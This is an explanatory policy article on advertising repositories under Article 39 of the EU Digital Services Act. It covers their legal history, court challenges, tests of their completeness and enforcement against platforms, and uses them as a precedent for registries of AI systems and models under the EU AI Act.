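# Advertising repositories under Article 39 of the EU Digital Services Act as a precedent for AI registries

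## What Article 39 requires and where it came from

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or spread information for other people. It dates from October 2022, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official database of legislation, lists it as in force. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). One of these duties, set out in Article 39, is to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show, called an advertising repository.

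The top tier consists of platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). On a platform, even people who have only seen content count as active users. Companies publish their own user counts every six months, and the Commission can rely on those or on other information. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company and include yearly risk assessments, independent audits and data access for vetted researchers.

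Article 39 applies only to designated services that carry advertising. The DSA defines an advertisement as information that a platform is paid to present and that promotes someone's message, whether for commercial or non-commercial ends. This covers a political party's paid campaign video as well as a shoe ad. Article 26 separately requires platforms to tell the person viewing an ad who is behind it and why they are seeing it, while Article 39 is meant to inform people who were not shown the ad.

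### Ads that only their targets see

Platforms target online ads at particular users, so people outside the target group may never learn that an ad ran, whereas anyone who walks past a billboard can complain about it. *Platform ad archives* (Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues, 2019) calls this an information asymmetry, because the platform and the advertiser know what they showed and to whom, while the regulators, journalists and rivals who might object do not. In politics, the asymmetry lets a candidate make conflicting promises to different groups of voters without the groups noticing. Researchers can scrape ads or recruit volunteers to collect them, as the newsroom ProPublica did on Facebook, but platforms can interfere with these efforts.

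The worry became urgent after the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. Facebook gave investigators in both countries some advertising data, but well over a year after the votes. In October 2017 US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required platforms to keep a public record of political ads. Within days Facebook announced that it would build an archive that largely followed the bill. The archive opened in May 2018, and Google and Twitter opened their own the same year. Leerssen and colleagues interpret these voluntary ad libraries as an attempt to prevent binding regulation, because the companies had no immediate commercial reason to build them.

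The libraries differed in which ads they covered and what they disclosed about each ad's audience. Google's covered only ads that mentioned an election or a candidate, while Facebook and Twitter in some countries also included "issue ads" on subjects such as immigration. Google published the age, gender and location criteria that the advertiser had chosen, plus its top five keywords. Facebook published the demographics of the people who had seen the ad, but not the advertiser's criteria. Twitter published both the criteria and the demographics.

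Leerssen and colleagues describe two uses for such an archive. The first is litigation in a broad sense, in which outsiders search for unlawful ads and then sue, tip off a regulator or ask the platform to take the ad down. The second is publicity, in which journalists and researchers expose practices that are lawful but objectionable, which may embarrass a company into changing them or push lawmakers to act. Both can also deter advertisers who know that anyone might look. All of this depends on people with the skill and motive to search the archive, and Leerssen and colleagues acknowledge that their existence cannot be assumed.

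It also criticizes the libraries as the companies built them. Facebook's method of spotting political ads risked catching ads for national parks and for products with "bush" in the name, and it missed ads on gun rights and health care policy. Facebook also didn't check at first who was paying. ProPublica found 12 political campaigns that industry groups had run under the names of non-existent non-profits, and Vice magazine got Facebook's approval to run ads in the names of sitting US senators. The platforms later began to ask for identity documents, which does little to stop a buyer who uses a proxy. The targeting data were far coarser than the options that the platforms sold to advertisers. When Facebook finally opened an application programming interface (API), which lets a program fetch records in bulk, bugs made it almost unusable.

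To avoid the problem of sorting political ads from other ads, the paper proposes publishing every ad and letting researchers decide which ones are political.

### From the 2020 draft to the final text

The Commission's draft of December 2020, in which the provision was Article 30, made the repository a legal duty covering all ads on very large platforms. Leerssen called it by far the most ambitious proposal of its kind in a 2021 commentary, *Platform ad archives in Article 30 DSA*. The wide scope probably also makes the duty harder to avoid, since a platform would have to give up advertising altogether. By contrast, when Canada required registers of political ads only, Google stopped selling political ads there, and when Washington State imposed disclosure rules on political ads, Google and Facebook both banned them in the state.

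The draft also listed just five items of information and required access only through an API, which is of little use to someone who cannot program. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, argued that the criteria an advertiser uses to exclude people matter at least as much as those used to include them, because discrimination would show in the exclusions (EDPS, 2021). It asked for each targeting criterion rather than only the "main parameters" in the draft, and pointed out that the person "on whose behalf" an ad runs could be the advertiser or an intermediary.

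Lawmakers accepted part of this. The final Article 39 adds exclusion criteria, the payer's identity, a search tool for ordinary users, a breakdown by country and a rule for removed ads, and it extends the duty to search engines. Lawmakers kept the word "main" and two features that Leerssen had criticised as steps back from the voluntary libraries. Entries have to stay up for only one year after an ad last runs, compared with seven years in Facebook's library, and they do not have to show what the advertiser spent, although every existing library did. Leerssen could find no policy reason for leaving spending out.

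### Article 39 clause by clause

EUR-Lex lists a March 2026 correction to the regulation that does not concern the English version, so the English wording in the Official Journal of the European Union is unchanged.

Paragraph 1 requires the repository to be in a specific section of the service's own website or app, with a "searchable and reliable tool that allows multicriteria queries" and with APIs. A user should therefore be able to combine filters, such as advertiser, country and month. Each entry must be available while the ad runs and for one year after it was last shown. The repository may not contain personal data about the people who saw the ad or could have seen it. This limits what the public can learn about some targeting methods, such as Facebook's "custom audiences", where the advertiser uploads a list of phone numbers or email addresses.

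The paragraph ends with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to ensure that the information is accurate and complete". This is weaker than it may look, because it requires only reasonable efforts towards completeness, the share of ads that should be in the repository that are actually there. The law does not qualify its requirement that the search tool be reliable, meaning that a reasonable query finds an ad that is in the repository every time.

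Paragraph 2 lists the minimum content of the repository:

- **(a)** The content of the ad, with the name of the product, service or brand and the subject matter.
- **(b)** The person or company on whose behalf the ad runs.
- **(c)** The person or company that paid, if different.
- **(d)** The period during which the ad ran.
- **(e)** Whether the advertiser aimed the ad at particular groups and, if so, the main targeting parameters, including any that shut groups out. A job ad that excluded older people should be visible here.
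- **(f)** Commercial posts that users have declared as such under Article 26(2). This brings in influencers, whose deals the platform does not sell, but only those who declare them.
- **(g)** The total number of people reached and, where applicable, the numbers in each member state for the groups that the advertiser targeted.

Recital 95 in the regulation's preamble says repositories should cover targeting criteria and "delivery criteria", meaning how the platform's systems chose who actually saw the ad, but this list omits the latter. If an advertiser targeted all adults and the platform's algorithm showed the ad mostly to men, point (g) would reveal only the audience's size and country.

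Paragraph 3 covers ads that the platform has taken down for alleged illegality or for breaking its terms. For these ads, the repository must replace points (a), (b) and (c) with a short account of the decision: what the platform did and where, the facts it relied on, whether software was involved, and the legal or contractual ground. If a court or authority ordered the removal, the account is a reference to the legal basis for the order. Because the paragraph says "alleged", the platform's own judgment is enough to trigger the exception.

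The Commission may issue guidelines on the structure, organisation and functions of repositories after consulting vetted researchers, the public and the board of national regulators. Another article requires the Commission to promote voluntary standards that would make different companies' repositories interoperable, but Article 39 does not prescribe a common format.

### One entry, before and after removal

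Suppose a company calling itself Brightfjord Capital runs an ad for an investment app on a very large platform. The ad promises returns of 12% a month and shows the face of a well-known television presenter, who knows nothing about it. It runs from 2 March 2026 until 6 March, when the platform removes it as a scam. All names and numbers are invented.

| Point | While the ad runs | After removal |
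| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Content | Image and text; "Brightfjord" app; investments | Absent |
| (b) On whose behalf | Brightfjord Capital Ltd | Absent |
| (c) Who paid | Kessler Media, an agency | Absent |
| (d) Period | From 2 March 2026 | 2 to 6 March 2026 |
| (e) Targeting | Germany and Austria, aged 55 and over, interested in pensions; excludes people who work in finance | Same |
| (f) Declared commercial posts | None | None |
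| (g) Reach | Running total, with figures for Germany and Austria | 412,000 people: 371,000 in Germany, 41,000 in Austria |
| Reasons for removal | None | Removed across the EU after a user's notice; broke the platform's rule against fraud |

A researcher could use the entries that remain to work out how many removed ads had targeted older people, how long they ran and how many people they reached, which gives some indication of how fast the platform acts. But the presenter cannot find a copy of the ad, a victim who searches for "Brightfjord" finds nothing, and a journalist cannot connect the ad to the next one the same agency pays for. Had the platform failed to spot the scam, the full entry would have stayed up until March 2027, so the repository is most informative about the scams the platform missed.

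Leerssen had noticed that the draft did not cover removals and suggested, as a compromise, hiding the offending content but keeping the buyer's identity and the spending data. Publishing a fraudulent ad for another year is clearly harmful, but the reason for also removing the name of the company behind it is less clear.

### Amazon's challenge

Amazon objected to the repository itself. After the Commission designated its online marketplace, Amazon Store, in April 2023, Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation or at least exempt it from two of the resulting duties, including Article 39. It argued that a repository would expose confidential information about its advertisers' campaigns, let competitors copy successful strategies, and drive advertisers to platforms too small to be designated. If a repository was required, Amazon argued, it would be enough to give access to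 researchers and authorities.

On 27 September 2023 the President of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish its repository while the case ran, although Amazon still had to compile it. On 27 March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice, the higher court, overturned the suspension, finding that the public interest behind the DSA outweighed Amazon's commercial interest.

On 19 November 2025, the General Court ruled on the merits in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), and Amazon lost on every point. The judges accepted that Article 39 interferes with the freedom to conduct a business and with the confidentiality of business information, but found the interference justified. Amazon had produced no evidence that advertisers would leave. The content of an ad is public by nature, and Amazon had not shown that outsiders were unable to infer the targeting from the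 platform and the product. According to Amazon's own economic study, the crucial secret was an ad's "success", but the study relied on research from 1953 and never defined the term. If it meant extra sales, Article 39 does not require anyone to publish them. Advertising also made up only 7% of Amazon's revenue.

The General Court reasoned that a public repository lets consumers see which ads they are getting and lets the media and consumer associations check for illegal or unsuitable products, especially those aimed at minors. Limiting access to researchers and authorities would make this harder. Leerssen and colleagues had made a similar case in 2019 for giving access to anyone who wants to search.

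The judgment supports repositories less strongly than its result suggests. In economic and social matters, EU judges give lawmakers wide discretion and step in only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The court therefore needed to find only that Article 39 "may" reduce certain risks, and it examined no evidence that any repository had done so. The judges also replied to the complaint that the repository would publish the names of private individuals who advertise. They said such people remain free to set up a company and appear under its name, but this is also a weakness of the repository, because a fraudster can do the same.

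### The argument from precedent

For someone who wants public records of AI, the attraction of Article 39 is that it exists. It is a legal duty on some of the world's largest technology companies, open to everyone, and it has survived a challenge in court. The argument from precedent has two premises:

1. Advertising repositories let outsiders find harms that they would otherwise miss.
2. The features that make this possible also exist for AI.

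The conclusion is that AI should have similar public records.

The first premise is an empirical claim that neither the text of Article 39 nor the Amazon judgment establishes. Leerssen and colleagues said it depends on good design and capable users.

Premise two depends on which features matter for the comparison. Ads and chatbot answers both reach their audiences privately. But an ad is also a discrete item with a buyer, a start date and an intended audience, and the platform already has this information because it sold the space. Whether AI offers anything equivalent depends on the kind of record. An AI registry has one entry for each system or model, filed by its developer or user, usually with a public body. An incident database has one entry for each harm or near-harm involving an AI system. An output archive stores what a system produced for its users, or a sample of it, and is the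 most similar of the three to an ad repository.

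## How well the repositories work

The argument from precedent depends on advertising repositories letting outsiders find harms they would otherwise miss. This requires that the platform has a repository, that the harmful ad is in it, that a reasonable search finds the ad, and that the entry is accurate. Researchers have tested whether ads are in the repositories and whether searches find them, but have done much less to check whether the entries are accurate.

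Most of the repositories existed by March 2024, but some were hard to use. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, commissioned the Finnish company CheckFirst to test them. The resulting report, *Full Disclosure* (2024), found that 11 large technology companies had opened repositories by that date. AliExpress required a user account and blocked the testers for scrolling too fast, and neither AliExpress nor Snapchat had an API. Only 5 of the 14 platforms CheckFirst analysed let users reach the repository from the main interface.

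### From the feed to the archive

Researchers can measure a repository's completeness by collecting ads from the platform's feed and looking for them in the repository. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Mozilla and CheckFirst captured 100 random ads on each platform, waited 24 hours and searched for them by keyword or advertiser.

| Service | Share of ads found a day later |
| --- | --- |
| LinkedIn, Snapchat, X, YouTube | 100% |
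| AliExpress | 99% |
| Pinterest | 87% |
| Instagram, TikTok | 83% |
| Bing | About 75% |
| Google Search | 67% |
| Facebook | 65% |
| Apple App Store, Booking.com, Zalando | No rate, because testers couldn't reliably match ads to entries |

These figures reflect both how complete the repositories are and how reliably their search works, since an ad the testers didn't find may have been missing or just hard to find. Google's figure is probably too low, partly because some of its ads take 48 to 72 hours to appear. Google also assembles many search ads from interchangeable pieces, so the exact version a tester saw may have no entry of its own.

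The test also looked only at day-old ads, which made the repository of X (formerly Twitter) look more complete. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) against X cites a longer test by a researcher at ISC-PIF, a Paris institute for complex systems. He drew a random sample of 250 from the 31,362 ads that 151 French users had seen on X between September 2023 and April 2024. Only 58% were in the repository, largely because X's tool returned nothing for accounts that had since been suspended or deleted. The Commission also saw ads disappear when it looked up a large advertiser in Germany. Its query returned more than 260 ads on 7 May 2024 but an empty file on 13 June, although some of the ads were less than a year old.

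X objected that the French sample was very small and came from the law's first months. The size isn't really the problem, because a random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. It is a fairer complaint that 151 users in one country may not be typical. But the missing ads matter more than their number suggests, because an account that X has suspended is more likely than most to have run something harmful. (The Commission puts Mozilla's X sample at ten ads, whereas Mozilla reports 100 per platform. It suggests that the shorter interval explains Mozilla's better result.)

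The most recent test is *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by ÖIAT, an Austrian research institute for applied telecommunications. In spring 2026, ÖIAT's researchers rated the browser versions of Meta's, TikTok's, Google's and Snapchat's repositories against 13 criteria taken from Article 39, some about access and search and others about the information given for each ad. They rated each criterion "yes", "partially yes", "partially no" or "no". They also picked ads from the platforms' feeds and searched for them in the repositories.

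ÖIAT found that none of the four fully complied. Meta came closest and Snapchat did worst, with TikTok and Google in between. The researchers couldn't find most of the ads they had seen in Snapchat's feed, and until March 2026 they could find hardly any. An update in April improved the archive significantly, but it still ranked last. ÖIAT gives no sample sizes or percentages, so its results can't be added to Mozilla's table. Still, Snapchat had scored 100% two years earlier, and a difference in method probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Snapchat has since added an API, which is an improvement.

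### Searching without knowing the answer

Even a complete ad repository is of limited use if people must know the advertiser before they can search it. Users can search Google's repository only by advertiser or web address, and Snapchat's only by the advertiser's exact username, so they can't find companies advertising miracle cures by searching for "miracle cure". Mozilla complained in 2024 that Google still offered no keyword search after six years of running an ad library.

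Meta's and TikTok's repositories can be searched by free text and filtered by criteria such as country and date. But ÖIAT found that obvious search terms on TikTok often miss relevant ads. On Meta, searching for a phrase copied from an ad's text doesn't reliably bring up the ad, and ads found once may be gone later.

X built the most restrictive tool. Users had to specify one advertiser, one member state and a time period. The results came as a spreadsheet that linked to each ad instead of including its content, so the record changed if the advertiser edited or deleted the post. Declared influencer posts were in a separate 13-gigabyte file, which was too big for ordinary software to open. It had at least 161 million rows, and every entry appeared to be repeated at least 57 times. The API returned an error even to subscribers who paid $100 a month.

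Each report also took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when it was empty. The European Commission found that the user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and that X released it only after the hundredth check. When the Commission's testers sent the hundred checks in quick succession, the report arrived within seconds. X confirmed the waiting time but denied slowing the tool on purpose, and blamed its technical architecture. At the normal speed, looking up one advertiser in all 27 member states takes an hour and a half, and looking up a hundred takes 150 hours.

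### What an entry is worth

Once a user has found an ad, the entry may still leave out what they need. The platforms differ a good deal here, as ÖIAT's results show:

| | Meta | TikTok | Google | Snapchat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad content | Complete | Video only, without description, hashtags or outgoing link | Complete | Complete, but link sometimes missing |
| Targeting | Age, gender, location | Age, gender, country; sometimes interests, audience lists and past interactions | Broad categories only | Age, gender |
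| Reach | Exact, by location, age and gender | Wide bands | Wide bands, one country at a time | Exact |
| Payer's name | Self-declared, optional verification | Self-declared | Self-declared, optional verification | Self-declared |
| Declared influencer posts | Own section, barely usable | Own section, barely usable | No section | Own section, barely usable |

Google's entries show that an advertiser used demographic criteria, but not whether these were age or gender. The targeting information for a job ad that excluded older people would therefore look the same as that for a shoe ad aimed at women. Reach is given in broad bands, one of which runs from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A researcher who wants Google's figures for the whole EU has to run 27 separate queries.

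The payer's name is the least reliable information in the repositories. All four platforms have fields for who paid and who benefits, but advertisers can enter whatever they like. Google and Meta offer verification using documents such as a company register extract or an official's identity card, and both say they will gradually make it compulsory, but many advertisers can still run ads without it. Mozilla's testers recorded whether the fields were filled in (on Facebook, 13% of ads lacked the beneficiary) but chose not to check whether the names were correct. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, points out that political labels have the same flaw, since advertisers classify their own ads and may mislabel them, by accident or on purpose.

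Paid influencer content is largely absent from the repositories because its inclusion depends on influencers declaring it. Mozilla cites a 2024 survey by the Commission and consumer authorities in which 97% of influencers posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. For the posts that do appear, ÖIAT found it unclear what product they promoted or who had paid for them.

### What outsiders have found

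Despite these faults, researchers have used ad libraries to investigate serious abuses. In April 2024 the non-profit AI Forensics published *No Embargo in Sight*, a study of probably Russian disinformation campaigns that bought ads on Facebook and Instagram before that year's European elections. The European Commission cited this study as its example of deceptive advertising that researchers had detected on Meta's services but couldn't have detected through X's repository. An expert from CheckFirst told the Commission that repeating the study on X would require much broader search functions. The comparison implies that Meta's searchable library made the detection possible, although the Commission doesn't describe how AI Forensics used it.

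Scams are the other main subject. CheckFirst's *Facebook Hustles* (June 2023) examined a scam operation that impersonated news organisations and online creators, and the research group Reset reported on large networks of fake advertisers on Facebook in October 2023. Mozilla cites both investigations when it calls ad libraries critical tools for the public, but again does not explain how much either relied on them.

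There is reasonable evidence that an archive can help to expose a harm, but much less on how often it does. All of these cases concern Meta, perhaps because its archive is the easiest to search. *Facebook Hustles* appeared before Article 39 applied to anyone, so any help its researchers got from an ad library came from Meta's voluntary one.

Abuses have sometimes come to light before the relevant ads were archived. Edelson, Chuang and colleagues note in *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* (2021) that Facebook added housing, job and credit ads to its library only after reports that advertisers were targeting them in discriminatory ways. An archive can also document individual ads without showing whether a platform's safeguards work. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (October 2026) concluded that the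 DSA had so far failed to make the effectiveness of those safeguards more transparent.

### Cleaning up for the inspectors

Once regulators use an archive to judge a platform, the platform has a reason to make the archive look good. ÖIAT reports indications that fraudulent ads are deliberately removed from Meta's library to make fraud look rarer during external audits. Its source is a 31 December 2025 Reuters article by Jeff Horwitz, based on documents about how Meta handled pressure to crack down on scammers.

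A platform can hide most of its scam ads from inspectors by deleting only the ones they are likely to find, because inspectors can't look at everything. They search for words that scammers tend to use, or for the names of celebrities scammers like to impersonate, and count the results. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the inspectors' usual terms match 500 of them. A platform that can guess the terms can run the same searches first and delete those 500. The inspectors then find nothing, although the other 9,500 ads are still running.

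Regulators want platforms to delete scam ads, and if the 500 ads also disappear from the platform, some users are better off, so the practice is hard to forbid. But it means the archive no longer reflects what users see, and the rule that strips removed ads of their content makes it even harder to reconstruct what happened. A regulator would do better to estimate the amount of fraud from ads collected in users' feeds, where the platform can't predict which ones will be checked.

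### Enforcement so far

The Commission has acted against two repositories, including TikTok's. On 15 May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's repository broke Article 39 because it gave too little information on ad content, targeting and payers and had an inadequate search function. On 5 December 2025 the Commission closed the matter by accepting binding commitments from TikTok to show complete ads with their links, add new information within 24 hours, disclose targeting and demographic reach, and offer better search filters. TikTok had between two and twelve months to comply, depending on the measure. When ÖIAT checked in April 2026, TikTok had implemented none of these measures, although the shortest deadlines had passed. The longest run out in December 2026.

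The Commission fined X €120 million on the same day it accepted TikTok's promises. This was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X's repository was one of three grounds for the fine, along with its paid "verified" checkmarks and its restrictions on researchers. X had argued that "reliable" means making an effort rather than achieving a result, that other platforms read the law the same way, and that the Commission had never issued guidelines. It also pointed out that independent auditors had found its repository compliant. The Commission found a breach anyway. A repository could evidently pass its audit even though a random sample turned up only 58% of the ads.

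The Commission initially kept its decision to fine X confidential. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026, and the Commission later published it, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, observes that most of the findings came from tests that researchers without inside information could repeat, and doubts that business secrets explain the secrecy. Public repositories also have the advantage that outsiders can show when they are broken.

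In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, which covers its ad repository. X promised faster responses, more information about each ad and working API access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). It will also add filters for ad content and targeting and display results on the page itself, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X has six months to make the changes, until January 2027, almost three and a half years after the duty began to apply to it. An external audit will follow. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it with some clarifications. X is still appealing against the fine, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

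In its latest case against Meta, the European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that the company had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads, millions of which had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns how Meta assesses and reduces the risk from such ads, not Article 39. As of April 2026, ÖIAT knew of no finding under Article 39 against Meta, Google or Snapchat.

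The Commission is now preparing the guidelines that X complained about. Between 4 November and 2 December 2026, it collected evidence from researchers, journalists, platforms and the advertising industry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). Mozilla had asked for such guidelines in 2024.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest proposal is a common data format, which would let a researcher follow one campaign across several platforms without reconciling their records by hand. CheckFirst has published one, the Standardised Digital Advertising Format, with support from groups such as AI Forensics and Who Targets Me. It has fields for the payer's legal name and VAT number, the history of the platform's moderation decisions, and the campaign's cost, which Article 39 does not require. A VAT number would let a journalist link ads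 from the same buyer, as long as the platform kept the number after removing the ad.

Edelson and colleagues would put all the data in one place. Under their proposal for the United States, platforms would send the content, targeting, placement, delivery and impressions of every ad to public databases run by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which would keep them available for up to seven years. A platform would have to take part if it let advertisers aim at very narrow audiences, published ads without human review, or reached more than a third of American adults. No company could then slow down the search tool or decide which fields to make searchable. But the platforms would still supply the data, so the agency would not automatically know if they left out an ad.

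Public hosting doesn't guarantee a good search tool either. US broadcasters have had to keep records of political ads since 1965 and have uploaded them to a Federal Communications Commission website since 2012. Edelson and colleagues describe a site where users have to pick a station, then a year, then a candidate, and end up with a PDF of contracts and invoices in no standard format, without the ads themselves.

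ÖIAT wants the Commission to require keyword search across the full text of ads and verification of advertisers. Verification would stop people from entering an invented name, but not from hiding behind a shell company. ÖIAT also calls for regular independent checks that compare the ads people actually see with the entries in the archive. These checks would need to be repeated on the same ads months later, because most of the known losses from X's archive appeared only over time.

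## Registries of AI systems and databases of AI incidents

Researchers found gaps in advertising repositories by collecting ads from users' feeds and looking them up. Outsiders can check a public record of AI in the same way only if they encounter the recorded items independently of the record, which depends on what it contains.

The table compares an ad repository with four AI records. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, provides for two of them: a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and reports of serious incidents. Researchers have proposed the model registry. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a voluntary collection.

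| | Ad repository | EU database of AI systems | Proposed model registry | Serious-incident reports | AI Incident Database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What one entry describes | An ad | A system, or a public body's use of it | A model or family of models | A harm | A harm or near-harm |
| What triggers it | The platform shows the ad | A company is about to market the system | A developer is about to release the model | The provider learns of the harm and links it to its system | Someone submits a report, usually a news article |
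| Who holds it | The platform | The European Commission | A national government | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | A non-profit |
| Who may read it | Anyone | Anyone, with exceptions such as policing | Mainly the government | Authorities | Anyone |
| How an outsider could notice a gap | Look up ads from a feed | Come across a system in use and look it up | Ask the developer for proof of registration | Hear of the harm from a victim or the press, then ask the authority | Look up a published report |

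### The AI Act's database

The European Commission's *Article 49*, the current text of the AI Act's registration rule, puts the main duty on a system's provider, the company that develops it or markets it under its own name. The provider must register before the system goes on the market. Registration requires a person to decide that the law applies and fill in a form, whereas a platform can generate ad entries automatically from its sales records.

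The duty covers uses listed in an annex to the Act. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit. Public authorities must also register their own use of such systems. Private companies don't have to, so the public could learn that a CV-sorting product exists and which countries it is sold in, but not which employers use it.

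The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the provider must file:

- contact details and the system's trade name
- its intended purpose, with a "basic and concise" description of its data and logic
- whether it is still on the market, and in which member states
- any certificate from an outside assessor, and the provider's own declaration that the system complies with the law
- the instructions for use

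The instructions for use may be the most useful item, because the AI Act requires them to cover the system's accuracy and known risks. The registry does not record how many people the system has assessed, which would correspond to an ad's reach. A public authority also adds summaries of its assessments of how the system affects fundamental rights and data protection.

Most of the database will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* says it should be free, machine-readable and searchable by keyword. Users could then search it without first knowing a company's name, which Google's ad repository requires.

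Systems for some of the most sensitive uses, namely law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries leave out the description of the system's logic, and a police force does not have to include its impact-assessment summaries. Systems that help to run critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Article 39 has no comparable exemption for types of advertiser, so a police recruitment ad has to appear like any other.

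### Systems that companies exempt themselves

A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the software only does preparatory work for a human decision. It must still register the system. Otherwise, outsiders checking whether the registry is complete could not tell a company that had exempted itself from one that had ignored the law.

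The Commission wanted to drop this registration requirement. In its January 2026 slides, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), it argued that this would cut costs while leaving strong safeguards in place, and that exempt providers would no longer risk liability for failing to register. The European Parliament and Council kept the requirement in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July to simplify the AI Act, which calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

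The regulation did delete two fields from these entries. In the original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they asked for a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and for the member states where the system was available. The entry will still name the legal condition that the provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition is met. (Article 49 still tells providers of exempted systems in the restricted section to file the second deleted field, apparently by oversight.)

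### When registration begins

The July regulation also postponed much of the AI Act, but it is unclear whether it postponed registration. For the listed uses, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The date for Section 5, which contains the registration requirement in Article 49, did not change. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* includes a report that registration appears to have been delayed to the second half of 2027, but that the unchanged article could mean companies had to register by August 2026.

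The later date is more plausible because Article 49 arguably has nothing to apply to until Section 1 applies. That section contains Article 6, which determines whether a listed system is high-risk and whether its provider may exempt it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk rules in general.

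A more lasting gap is that the Act will exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specify that this exemption covers the whole model, so a company that sold one copy before then can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a CV-sorting product launched in November 2027 could stay out of the database for years, although software changes often enough that it may lose the exemption.

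A person who has seen an ad on a very large platform can be fairly sure that it belongs in the repository. It is harder to tell whether an AI product belongs in the database. Suppose an applicant in 2028 learns that an employer used AI to reject her, and manages to find out the product's name. If she can't find it in the database, the provider may have broken the law. But the product may also predate the rules or be too simple to count as AI, since the Commission's guidelines exclude basic statistical methods such as linear regression.

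### What existing registers contain

Public bodies have kept registers of their own algorithms since 2020, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect from AI registries. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) audited the two main registers in Germany, both voluntary. MaKI (in English, "marketplace of AI opportunities") covers public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS), funded by the federal research ministry, lists 1,305 projects, mostly from research and industry.

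The researchers took a 2025 proposal for a national German register, turned its requirements into checklists and compared them with what any visitor to the two sites could see. They marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or, when outsiders couldn't check it, "no access". Then they grouped the items by goal, with some items counting towards several goals. These are the results for six of the twelve main subgoals, in that order:

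| Goal | MaKI | PLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed information on each system | 25 / 5 / 2 / 1 | 23 / 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Review of the data submitted | 2 / 0 / 0 / 8 | 3 / 0 / 2 / 5 |
| Data that the public can understand and use | 10 / 5 / 4 / 2 | 10 / 5 / 5 / 1 |
| Reports and feedback for citizens | 4 / 3 / 0 / 6 | 6 / 3 / 1 / 3 |
| Traceability and reporting duties | 2 / 3 / 0 / 12 | 3 / 3 / 2 / 9 |
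| Consistency with the EU database | 24 / 4 / 1 / 4 | 20 / 9 / 1 / 3 |

The first row makes MaKI look better than it is. All items have equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing risk assessment. MaKI also gets credit for fields that are often blank. For example, Peljto and colleagues found the field for data protection assessments empty for every system they analysed. For eight of the ten items on data review, they couldn't tell what MaKI does.

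The audit could not measure completeness either, because nobody has a list of all the AI systems that German authorities use. MaKI had 115 active systems in May 2026, up from 46 at its launch in January 2025, but this could be most of them or very few. The audit did find that the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police had no entries, despite credible reports of AI in German law enforcement. It also cites a 2024 Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen, which found that more than half of the municipalities in the Netherlands had registered nothing. Outsiders could identify both gaps because they knew which bodies might have filed. Missing entries are much harder to notice when a body has filed some, for example when a city has ten entries but should have fifteen.

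### Registries of models

Article 49 covers systems built for particular uses, while another proposal is to register the large general-purpose models on which many systems run. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed legally requiring developers to report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They suggested a threshold near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Leading models have long since passed it, so a registry would have to keep revising its threshold or accept a growing number of entries.

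McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in more detail in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Their threshold would have covered the next generation of frontier models but not those released by September 2024. Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Besides the items in the earlier proposal, they would report the computing power and hardware used, an outline of the architecture, whether the model is open-source, how they protect it from theft or tampering, the results of any tests they had run, and how they monitor the model after release. The registry would not set safety standards or require a licence.

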